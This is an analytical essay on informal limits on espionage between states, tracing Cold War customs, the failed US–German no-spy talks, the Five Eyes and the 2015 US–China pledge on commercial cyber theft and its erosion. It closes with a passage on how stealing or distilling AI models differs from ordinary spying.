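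The customs also protect officers much better than the local people they recruit. In June 1985 the KGB seized Paul Stombaugh, a CIA officer on his way to meet Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who had supplied the agency with radar secrets for years. The Soviet government expelled Stombaugh and executed Tolkachev. According to Martina in *CIA Recruits Chinese Military Officers in Humint Push*, China reportedly killed or imprisoned numerous American sources between 2010 and 2012. A state that catches one of its own citizens spying regards him as a traitor and does not have to respect any claim to him by the foreign service that recruited him.

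### What did the CIA and the KGB agree?

The best-documented American–Soviet understanding about collecting intelligence was between the two armies. In April 1947 their commanders in occupied Germany signed an agreement that let each keep a small liaison mission in the other's zone, with passes to travel outside restricted areas. Each side soon used its mission to watch the other's forces. Both armies tolerated this for more than forty years, although their soldiers often chased, blocked and detained mission members.

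In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer whose team was inspecting a tank shed in East Germany. The two commanders met, and in April the State Department announced that the Soviets had agreed not to use force or weapons against members of the mission again. Within days the Soviet embassy disputed that the Soviets had promised this. The missions continued until German reunification in 1990, probably because each army valued its own too much to expel the other's.

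Evidence about the intelligence services themselves comes mostly from memoirs. Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's Soviet division at the end of the Cold War, described a back channel to the KGB, code-named Gavrilov, in *The Main Enemy* (2003), written with the journalist James Risen. Senior officers used the channel to raise matters that neither service wanted to put through diplomats. Other retired officers have mentioned it too, so it very likely existed. Without the records of the meetings, it is hard to say whether the two sides used it to set limits or just to ask each other questions.

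Former officers also often say that the CIA and the KGB had a rule against killing each other's staff, but no published document records one. The two services do seem to have avoided such killings, though the reason is unclear. If each side held back only because it feared retaliation, the restraint meets Lipson's test for tacit cooperation, since each would have been exposed if the other had stopped holding back. But killing an officer also achieves little, because his service will send a replacement whom the other side must identify from scratch. Each service might therefore have held back whatever the other did.

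The "Moscow Rules" are tips for officers working under heavy surveillance, so they are not evidence of any understanding between states. Museums and websites present them as the code of Cold War spies, and novelists did much to make the phrase famous.

### Germany asks for a promise

In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the United States had offered Germany a "no-spy agreement". Germany's election was six weeks away. In October it emerged that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently targeted Merkel's mobile phone, and she said that spying among friends was unacceptable. The White House answered that it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so before.

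The United States and Germany never had a shared understanding about spying on each other. German officials wanted a written commitment that neither side would spy on the other's government or steal its companies' secrets. In 2015 German media published emails between Merkel's foreign policy adviser and his White House counterpart, which showed that the Americans had avoided making any such promise before the election. President Obama said in May 2014 that it was "not quite accurate" that his government had offered such an agreement and then withdrawn it.

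In January 2014 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the talks had almost collapsed. It quoted a German official as complaining, "We're getting nothing," and said the Americans would not promise to stop spying on other German politicians or say how long they had eavesdropped on Merkel.

The United States seems to have objected mainly to setting a precedent. The *New York Times* reported in December 2013 that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, had told the Germans that the United States would not do so. If Germany had received a promise, France and a dozen other allies would have asked for the same. A secret accord might have avoided this problem, but Pofalla had already announced the agreement on television.

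Germany also had little to offer. The United States collected far more in Germany than Germany did in the United States, and it could expect the German services to keep cooperating because they relied on American warnings about terrorism. But the spying was less one-sided than German officials implied. The parliamentary panel that oversees the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, later found that the BND had spied on the embassies and government offices of European and NATO partners, so a general promise not to spy on friends would have been awkward for Berlin as well.

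Germany got a unilateral American policy. In January 2014 Obama said the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a "compelling national security purpose". He did not name the allies, and only Washington could decide what was compelling. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that his administration had used the exception to keep listening to Netanyahu.

The policy did not cover human agents. In July 2014 German police arrested a BND employee who had sold documents to the CIA, and the German government told the CIA's chief officer in Berlin to leave the country. Governments seldom do this publicly to an ally. Washington probably learned more about what Germany would not accept from the expulsion than from the months of talks.

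### What the Five Eyes promised one another

German officials envied the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose members are widely believed not to spy on one another. The partnership grew out of an Anglo-American agreement on intercepted communications, signed in March 1946 and declassified in 2010. The agreement commits the parties to share almost everything they collect from "foreign" communications, and defines a foreign country as any except the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire. This definition excludes the partners' own communications from the joint effort, but the agreement does not plainly promise that they will never spy on one another.

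The promise seems to have developed later, and it has an exception. In November 2013 the *Guardian* published a draft NSA directive from 2005, leaked by Snowden. It described a common understanding that the United States and Britain would not target each other's citizens, although each reserved the right to do so alone when its national interest required it. The draft set out how NSA staff could get approval to target a partner's citizens without telling the partner. It is unclear whether the directive ever took effect in that form. Another leaked document showed that in 2007 Britain had agreed to let the NSA keep and analyse data it had accidentally collected about British people.

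Obama was asked about these arrangements in February 2014, when the French president visited Washington. He replied that the United States did not have a no-spy agreement with any country. His answer is consistent with the leaked draft, since a habit of restraint that either side may suspend without notice barely counts as an agreement.

The public record has little evidence of serious violations among the five. The understanding may have lasted because it rarely requires members to give up something they want. They already share most of their intercepts, so they may have less need to spy on each other, and a member caught stealing secrets could lose access to what the others share.

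### "We spy like hell on them too"

On 15 May 2026, as President Trump flew home from a summit in Beijing, reporters asked whether he had raised Chinese hacking and spying with President Xi Jinping. Trump said he had, and that Xi had "talked about attacks that we did in China", according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026). He said of the Chinese, "We spy like hell on them too", and claimed to have told Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about."

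American presidents rarely say openly that the United States spies on its rivals, but Trump did so repeatedly. In September, days before Xi was due in Washington, he told reporters that perhaps the Chinese were spying but "we spy on them too", and in the same conversation he called relations good, according to Petrov's report for Russian state television, *Трамп рассказал журналистам, что США шпионят за КНР* (2026). At an election rally on 1 November, he said the United States spied on both Russia and China and did it better than they did, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump reveals U.S. collects intelligence on Russia and China* (2026). Later that month, Fox News asked whether he planned to tell Xi to stop. He saw no need, according to *特朗普：美国在间谍活动方面比中国更成功* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the Chinese would ask him to stop, and he was not sure that he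 would.

The only account of what Xi said is Trump's, so it is weak evidence of a mutual admission. Defense One thought the account suggested some acknowledgement from Beijing, but Trump described Xi complaining about American attacks, not admitting to Chinese ones. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of CSIS, a Washington research institute, read it as Xi steering the conversation away from China's own hacking. Chinese officials routinely deny such charges.

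Trump's remarks did little to weaken Washington's ability to deny a specific act of spying. If China catches an American agent, Washington can still deny that he is one. Nobody in Beijing doubted that the United States spied on China, and Trump did not identify any operation. *'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026) quotes him as saying in November, "I can't tell you what we do."

Trump gave up part of his freedom to condemn Chinese spying. Stein (2026), a journalist who covers intelligence, called the remarks a sharp departure from Trump's 2016 and 2020 campaigns, when he repeatedly denounced China's theft of American intellectual property. Williams and Badgi thought he had conceded that American and Chinese cyber activities were equivalent, and that this may have added to the uncertainty between the two countries.

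An admission could in principle strengthen a tacit rule. Two governments that stop pretending can discuss which kinds of spying they find intolerable, and a leader who says "we all do this" can also say what is off limits. Trump made no such distinction when a reporter on the plane asked about Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers that American officials say has infiltrated power grids and water systems so that China could disrupt them in a war over Taiwan. He said it was "very possible" that China was doing this and that "we're doing things to them". The Atlantic's *Donald Trump’s Nixon Moment That Wasn’t* objected that states accept espionage within limits, while planting cyber weapons in another country's civilian infrastructure in peacetime is "something else entirely". It argued that by treating the two alike, Trump told Beijing that planting such weapons would have no political consequences.

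That may give too much weight to an offhand answer, but CSIS points to firmer evidence of the same attitude. In December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, an intrusion into American telephone networks that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because some officials feared sanctions would endanger a trade deal. As the Pollard case shows, punishment can mark the limit of what a state will tolerate. When a government withholds punishment and then dismisses the spying in public, its rival cannot tell where that limit is.

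Some limits may still exist, since Beijing soon objected specifically to spying on companies. On 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference that competition with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector. China's commerce ministry accused him of calling Chinese companies legitimate targets, though that phrase appears to be the ministry's paraphrase. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Ellis had "ripped off the fig leaf" from covert theft.

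In *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of ignoring its own limits on spying. It cited a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order, which forbid American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Neither document was a promise to China. The United States did make China a promise in 2015, on commercial cyber theft, but the ministry did not mention it. Ellis had not clearly breached the American rule, because it allows agencies to spy on companies for national security.

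David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, wanted to abolish the rule. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, he proposed stealing technology from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and sharing it with American firms in a few designated fields. Guancha's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, notes that the Trump administration had not revoked the ban. It also quotes the former American diplomat Peter Chase, who warned that choosing which firms get the secrets would invite corruption. Cohen's call for repeal suggests he thought the ban had some effect.

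Trump's remarks seem to have confirmed what was already known, that each side expects the other to spy for national security. They set no limit on spying, and they made it harder for Washington to object when China goes further.

### Why rules about spies last longer than rules about secrets

The customs that have lasted longest between rivals concern what happens to people after they are captured. A government usually learns fairly soon that one of its officers is in a foreign prison, and it can arrest someone in return without defining espionage or revealing its methods. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its promise, because a violation is likely to be detected and retaliation is quick. When a service breaks a limit on what it may take, detection is less likely and retaliation is slower.

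Informal limits on targets and methods have mostly appeared between friendly states. The United States and Israel had a rule against using paid agents, the Five Eyes largely avoid spying on one another's citizens, and Obama promised allied leaders limits on American surveillance. In each case the parties had valuable cooperation to lose, but the limits still had exceptions or gave way under pressure. China and the United States share far less intelligence, so threatening to withhold it would give either side less leverage.

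The customs about prisoners may even increase espionage. An officer who expects to come home after a year or two in prison will take risks he would refuse if capture meant death, and his service will find it easier to send him.

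## What did the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft achieve?

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The pledge is the closest precedent for an explicit but non-binding limit on state theft of technology. In it, two rivals publicly agreed to restrict what their intelligence services could take.

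Each government published its own list of the visit's outcomes rather than a jointly signed text. The White House issued *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The key sentence of the pledge is the same in both lists. In the Chinese list, the pledge is in item 48 of 49.

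### What the sentence banned

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" commercial cyber theft. The promise covers an army unit that hacks a company on orders, but it covers hackers hired by a company only if the government knowingly helps them. Xi told Obama that, with 1.3 billion people, he could not guarantee how everyone on Chinese soil would behave. According to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama accepted this because he could not guarantee the behavior of every American either. He wanted both governments to refrain from sponsoring theft and to act against it when they learned of it.

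The word "knowingly" weakens the second of those expectations, because the sentence doesn't oblige a government to find out. An official who suspects that a contractor is selling stolen designs has a reason not to ask. The American law professor Jack Goldsmith had doubted the pledge from the start. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016), he wrote that hackers with government ties might exploit the "very fuzzy" line between China's public and private sectors.

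The ban covers only "cyber-enabled theft", so an intelligence service could still bribe an engineer to carry the same files out on a memory stick. In a less noticed sentence in item 11 of the Chinese list, both countries affirm that states should not misappropriate intellectual property by any means to help their own companies. This "should" is weaker than the "will" of item 48.

The pledge protects intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information. This includes designs, price lists and negotiating plans, but not government files or personal records. Earlier in 2015, the United States had discovered that hackers had taken about 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles federal employees' files. American officials suspected China, and the pledge would not have prevented a similar theft.

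The last condition is that the thief must intend to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge therefore did not cover spying for national security, even when the target was a company. Segal and Laskai noted in *A New Old Threat* that defence contractors and makers of technology with both civilian and military uses might fall outside the pledge.

Intent is also very hard to prove. The American security company FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic purposes equally well. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) concluded that it was difficult to classify such a theft without seeing what the thief did with the data. Even investigators who strongly suspect a theft's purpose may be unable to identify who benefited. American prosecutors implied that hackers who stole files from the American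 subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German solar company, had passed them to Chinese exporters of solar products. Greg Austin, who studies Chinese cyber policy, pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) that about 400 firms fit that description.

A government accused of breaking the pledge could deny the hacking, deny knowing about it, or say that it had acted for national security. The last defence would mean admitting to espionage, so China relied on denial.

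The two sides also gave up very different amounts. Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, so the pledge required nothing new of it. For China, the pledge potentially required a substantial change in behavior, unless Beijing had already decided to make that change.

In his own version at the news conference, Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". He did not mention commercial advantage. Taken literally, his wording would have protected the blueprints of American fighter jets, but neither government seems to have read it that way.

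### Threats before the visit

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of cyber theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. American officials had complained about such theft for some time, but now they had public evidence. They lost some of that advantage within months, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying gave China an easy reply.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers for stealing from companies that included Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. These were the first US charges against foreign government personnel for commercial cyber espionage. Nobody expected a trial. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues and warned that the charges endangered cooperation.

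In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, including those that profited from stolen trade secrets. By the end of August newspapers had reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese targets. On 16 September Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show the Chinese this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset", which *Obama to China* (Newmyer 2015) called a blunt warning. He also called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

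US sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate an agreement before Xi arrived. Obama did not withdraw the threat of sanctions in return. Standing next to Xi, he said he would apply sanctions to cyber criminals "either retrospectively or prospectively", and that the question now was whether actions would follow words. The pledge contained no penalties, but both governments knew the United States might impose sanctions if it failed.

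### Why it was not a treaty

The two sides chose an informal pledge largely because they had a few weeks to reach an agreement before Xi Jinping's visit, which fits Lipson's point about urgent bargains. Secrecy played no part in the choice. Washington wanted to distinguish publicly between acceptable and unacceptable spying, and Beijing wanted the visit to succeed.

A treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats. Earlier that month they had tried to block the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Obama had also chosen not to submit as a treaty. Senators would probably have asked how anyone could check whether China was complying, and whether the ban might one day restrict American agencies. But Obama could have avoided a vote by making a legally binding executive agreement, so the need for Senate approval does not fully explain why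 the pledge had no legal force.

Another reason may be that the Americans did not think the subject was ready for law. Obama said the rules in this area were "not well developed" and that he hoped to build something "enforceable and clear" with other countries. He called the pledge a "common understanding". The published sentence is firmer, saying the two countries "agree", a verb that American drafters usually avoid in non-binding texts. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues also called it an agreement in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, written for Congress a few weeks later. Still, a line in a summit fact sheet is a typical political commitment, and there is little sign that either government meant to create a legal obligation.

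Verifying compliance would have required proof that hackers had stolen business secrets after the pledge, that a government had directed or knowingly helped them, and that the purpose was commercial. A victim's computer logs may show what the hackers took and when. Proving a government's role usually requires intelligence from inside the other country, which the accuser will not want to reveal. To establish a commercial purpose, inspectors would have had to search Chinese companies' files for stolen designs, and American companies would have had to accept the same searches.

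The presidents set up a dialogue in which ministers would meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and a hotline for urgent problems. Under item 48, the ministers' task was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. The agreement did not make anyone responsible for judging whether either government had kept the pledge on commercial theft.

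### What FireEye counted

The best figures on what happened next come from a June 2016 FireEye study of 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Using its investigations and sensors in its customers' networks, FireEye identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 were in American organisations and 80 were in organisations in 25 other countries. The company charted the number of intrusions active each month but did not print the totals, so the following figures are other writers' approximate readings of the chart.

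| Month | Active intrusions | Who read the chart |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal and Laskai |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Dark Reading |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* is reasonably consistent with the other two accounts. The number of active intrusions fell by about 30 in the fifteen months to July 2015, and by another 30 over the next two months. Only about a tenth of the decline came after the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the presidents met.

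Reporters often misleadingly described these figures as attacks per month. If FireEye had counted each of the 262 intrusions only in the month it began, the average would have been six or seven a month. For the count to reach 60 or 70, the typical intrusion must have stayed active for several months. The decline could therefore mean that fewer hackers were getting in, that victims were removing them sooner, or both. The counts for the last few months may also be too low, because companies often discover an intrusion long after it starts.

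A bigger limitation is that the chart includes intrusions into public bodies and does not separate commercial theft, which the pledge banned, from spying for national security. FireEye did describe some of the corporate break-ins that continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company, and another prepared to remove files about American military projects from a European consultancy. Three groups broke into four semiconductor firms. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network after the pledge in any of the cases it listed. It had evidence of hackers in networks where they might have been stealing for commercial gain, but no evidence of a clear breach of the pledge.

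The company at least had no commercial reason to invent the decline, because it made money by defending clients from hackers. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese hacking.

American officials broadly agreed that Chinese hacking declined after the pledge. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had called himself "somewhat of a skeptic" when it was announced. But by April 2016 Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, was testifying that hacking from China had declined, and that summer the CIA director said the agencies were uncovering fewer attacks. Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Suzanne Spaulding, who led an American delegation to Beijing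 in June 2016 for the new dialogue, was more cautious and said it was too early to judge.

### Why did the hacking fall?

The pledge cannot have caused a decline in intrusions that began in 2014, though it may have kept the number low afterwards. FireEye suggested that Beijing might have ordered a lull before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassment, but that would not by itself explain why the number stayed low for at least eight months after he went home.

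American pressure fits the timing better, since the decline began soon after the indictment of May 2014. Goldsmith doubted that China had simply given in to it, because the penalties the United States had imposed or threatened were not very large. He argued that Xi had more likely learned from the indictment what his own officers were doing. John Carlin, the prosecutor in charge of the case, had similarly suggested at Harvard that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what others were doing. On this account, the United States helped Xi discipline his army, and the two governments cooperated without quite intending to.

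Xi had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. He began a campaign against corruption after taking power in late 2012, and in January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers. Some of the hacking may have been private business. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was complying with the agreement only because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. He thought losing access to stolen secrets hurt individual companies and army units much more than it hurt China.

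Military reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the early decline. Xi moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, after most of the drop in the count had occurred. Commanders may have begun preparing earlier, but there is little public evidence of that.

The remaining possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Unit 61398 had carelessly let its members check Facebook through the equipment they used for hacking. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, imagined superiors telling the hackers, "Guys, cool the hot-rodding", and ordering them to steal only what was worth stealing and to be less obvious. Segal and Laskai thought Beijing might never have intended to give up commercial espionage. It could have been planning all along to move the work from easily detected army units to more skilled people in the Ministry of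 State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and collected a diplomatic reward for doing so.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If army reform caused the apparent decline, intrusions by military units should have fallen while those by the Ministry of State Security did not. If concealment was responsible, investigators should later have found many intrusions dating from the supposedly quiet period. They did find some, including those by the group APT10, which spent those years breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems. This gave it a way into the clients' networks that the clients were unlikely to notice.

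Comparing countries would be the best test of the pledge. China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015 and to Australia and Canada in 2017. If the promises reduced hacking, intrusions in each country should have dropped after China made its promise to that country. FireEye published no monthly figures by country, but it reported an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries from mid-2014, when none of them had a pledge. This suggests causes inside China. But Segal and Laskai wrote that China hacked more in Southeast Asia in 2015 as it hacked less in the United States, and FireEye followed one group that stopped attacking American organisations and then broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. That looks more like a response to American pressure.

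Domestic reform and American pressure probably account for most of the decline. Daniel McWhorter, a vice president at FireEye, thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. If he was right, the promise required fairly little further change from China at first. It may still have mattered for a year or two by giving Chinese officials a reason not to return to their earlier practices.

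### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

The Trump administration at first endorsed the pledge. In October 2017, American and Chinese ministers met in Washington and said that both governments would continue to carry out what Obama and Xi had agreed in 2015. A year later, American officials said that China had violated the pledge.

In March 2018, the Office of the United States Trade Representative found that China was conducting and supporting thefts from American companies' networks. Its *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer*, published that November, reported that the thefts had become more frequent and more sophisticated. It quoted the security firms CrowdStrike, which saw Chinese state hacking increasing in pace and volume, and FireEye, which said that dormant groups had become active again. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said on 1 November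 that China's commitment had obviously "not been kept".

The trade office was not neutral, because it had already imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods and needed to justify them. Its evidence of an increase was mostly remarks by security companies and a survey of their staff. It had no monthly figures comparable to FireEye's, so these documents don't show how far the hacking returned towards its 2013 level.

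The South China Morning Post reported that Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was asked at a conference on 8 November whether China was violating the agreement. He answered, "We think they are," but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that the matter was not black and white. Bloomberg reported that he also told the conference that China's behaviour had eroded over the past year and was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A partial and temporary improvement would explain both statements.

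Criminal charges offer more detail, but most of the well-known cases lack at least one element of a clear breach.

| Case | Did prosecutors allege a state role? | Was it hacking? | Did it happen after the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, November 2017 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Jet engine hackers, October 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu Yanjun, October 2018 | Yes | No | Yes |
| APT10, December 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly |

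In the Boyusec case, the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. The theft from Trimble took place in the months after the pledge, and prosecutors said its purpose was commercial. But they did not accuse the Chinese government, although outside researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security. The public evidence left open whether Beijing had "knowingly" supported the theft.

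The jet engine case had the best evidence of a state role, but the alleged intrusions ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. Prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers, six hackers and two employees of a French aerospace company over a campaign against 13 firms. The hackers wanted data on a turbofan engine for airliners while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own. One of the employees told an officer that "the horse was planted this morning", referring to malware.

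Xu Yanjun, another intelligence officer, pursued an American engine maker's designs for composite fan blades. He cultivated one of its employees, had him invited to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and later arranged to copy the contents of his work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to meet the employee. Xu's operation was ordinary spying with a human source, so it arguably fell outside item 48, but it conflicted with the broader sentence in item 11, which American officials seldom mentioned.

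The charges against two members of APT10 came closest to describing a breach of the pledge. Prosecutors said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security and continued hacking into 2018, and that the group had stolen from dozens of technology companies. The group had also taken the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is security espionage. Prosecutors did not publicly trace the companies' files to a Chinese competitor. The scale and choice of targets make a commercial purpose likely, but China could still deny it.

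Segal and Laskai offered two explanations for the return of hacking. Beijing may have only ever meant to stop getting caught, or the Trump administration's tariffs and restrictions on Chinese investment and telecoms companies may have left China with little to gain from keeping the promise. The second explanation fits the condition for keeping promises, since a state that expects to lose the other side's cooperation anyway has less reason to keep its word. It also fits Joyce's timing, because the trade conflict worsened over the same year. The two explanations are compatible, and different Chinese agencies may have acted for different reasons.

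### How the promise spread

Other governments soon wanted the same promise. Britain obtained one during Xi's visit to London in October 2015. In November, G20 leaders meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft for commercial advantage. Australia and Canada reached understandings with China in 2017. Segal and Laskai also list a statement by the G7, but China is not a member.

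The G20 and British versions omit "knowingly", which makes their wording slightly stricter than the original. The G20 version also replaces "will" with "should", which partly offsets this. The G20 has no procedure for examining complaints, and several of its members regularly hack one another.

The wider norm was useful mainly because it gave other countries grounds to object. When the United States announced the APT10 charges in December 2018, Britain said publicly that the hacking broke China's promises to Britain and to the G20. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan also criticised China. In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for hacking, on six people including two Chinese nationals whom it linked to the APT10 campaign. China thus faced some consequences from governments that had no part in the September 2015 bargain, but not enough to make it stop.

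### What is left of the pledge

Neither government appears to have formally renounced the pledge, but by 2026 it had little practical force. The ministers held no further meetings under the dialogue after October 2017, so it lapsed without either side having to announce its end. The Office of the United States Trade Representative concluded in May 2024 that China had "even become more aggressive" in acquiring foreign technology, particularly through hacking.

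Trump's remarks in 2026 about American spying on China blurred the distinction Obama had pressed Xi to accept between spying for national security and stealing secrets to help companies. When China protested that September about the CIA's interest in Chinese companies, it did not invoke the pledge. If Washington adopted David Cohen's proposal to steal Chinese technology for American firms, and did so by hacking, it would break its own side of the pledge, which had not required it to give anything up.

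### Would a treaty have done better?

The pledge weakened partly because it was informal. A treaty might have required regular meetings and formal notice of withdrawal, so the dialogue could not have faded away unnoticed. It would also have put somewhat more of China's reputation at stake. But a change of leader does not explain this case very well, although the usual worry about informal promises is that a new leader will disown them. The Trump administration reaffirmed the pledge, and Xi was still in power when the hacking returned.

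A treaty would not have solved the more serious problems. The victim would still have needed to prove the theft, the state's role, the date and the commercial purpose. If it had an 80 per cent chance of proving each, independently of the others, it would prove all four only about 41 per cent of the time. A binding agreement would not have improved those odds or made American agencies more willing to publish their evidence.

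The pledge might have worked better if the presidents had dropped "knowingly", required each government to investigate credible complaints, or protected certain kinds of company whatever the thief's motive. The last change would have required both countries to give up some spying for national security, and neither was likely to agree. None of these changes needed a treaty, and the British and G20 texts, which are also informal, leave out "knowingly".

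A treaty would also have been vulnerable to the trade war. The two governments did sign a binding trade agreement in January 2020, with a chapter on intellectual property and a procedure for disputes. It required both countries' laws to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade secret theft, but neither government made any promise in it about its own hacking.

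## How does stealing an AI model differ from ordinary espionage?

The 2015 pledge protected designs and price lists, which are only parts of a business. A thief with the drawings of a jet engine, for example, still has to learn how to make the blades. Stealing an AI model's weights is closer to stealing the finished engine, because anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

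A rival can also gain from a model without obtaining its weights. It can get training methods from an insider, ask the public version millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, or find out how advanced the developer's work is. People often use "AI theft" to cover several of these acts, which makes it harder to see what an agreement could limit.

| Act | What the rival gains | Is it theft? | How might the victim find out? |
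|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The whole model, ready to run | Clearly | Traces of a break-in or of a very large transfer |
| Taking training methods through an insider | Part of the knowledge needed to build models | Clearly, if the insider takes confidential files | Records of who opened which files, or a tip |
| Distilling a model through its public interface | An imitation of some of its abilities | Disputed | Odd patterns in customers' accounts |
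| Watching progress without taking anything | A better estimate of the developer's position | No, though the method may be illegal | Often it would not |

### What a single copy is worth

Ordinary spying usually yields its gains gradually. Adolf Tolkachev passed Soviet radar secrets to the CIA for years, until his arrest. Suppose an agent's reports are worth 1 unit a month and he could continue for 20 months. A victim that catches him after five months prevents the loss of 15 units. But if an intelligence service copies an AI model worth 20 units in one operation, a victim that finds out five months later prevents none of the loss. The thief has the whole gain before anyone can respond, so only the fear of later punishment can restrain it.

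The fear of losing another state's help may also do less to deter the theft of AI models. Friendly states have limited their spying on each other mainly because each wanted the other's help in future. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, warned that AI systems are beginning to accelerate their own development, so a thief might use a stolen model to build its successor. A government that expected one model to decide the contest over AI would care little about losing that help.

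The victim also cannot get a stolen model back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but copies kept circulating. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) argued that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond to an emergency. The government can ask an American company to switch off a dangerous model, but it has no such influence over a copy in a foreign data centre.

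The LLaMA leak also shows why a stolen copy may be worth less than it seems. By July 2023 Meta had published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its distillation traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Rivals evidently want the newest model. If models keep improving this fast, a thief has to steal again every few months, and each theft puts the next one at risk. This restores some of the repeated dealing that informal promises depend on.

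A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. A stolen model might therefore serve far fewer users than the original, though an army or a research team may not need to serve many. A single theft matters most if the model can do much of the work of AI research, because the victim might then never regain its lead. Developers disagree about how close current models are to that point.

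### One file for an army and a company

The 2015 pledge's distinction between commercial theft and national security espionage was already hard to apply to navigation software. It is nearly useless for a general model, because the same model can search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks and write advertising copy.

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the US government has an interest beyond protecting American firms in keeping abilities extracted from American AI models out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. It cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies and the armed forces share technology. A Chinese intelligence service that copied a model for the army could truthfully say its purpose was national security, even if a company later received the same file.

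American rules have a similar gap. They ban agencies from taking trade secrets to benefit American companies, but not from copying a Chinese model to learn what it could do in a war. An agency might have less reason to copy one, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

### Victims that may not know or may not tell

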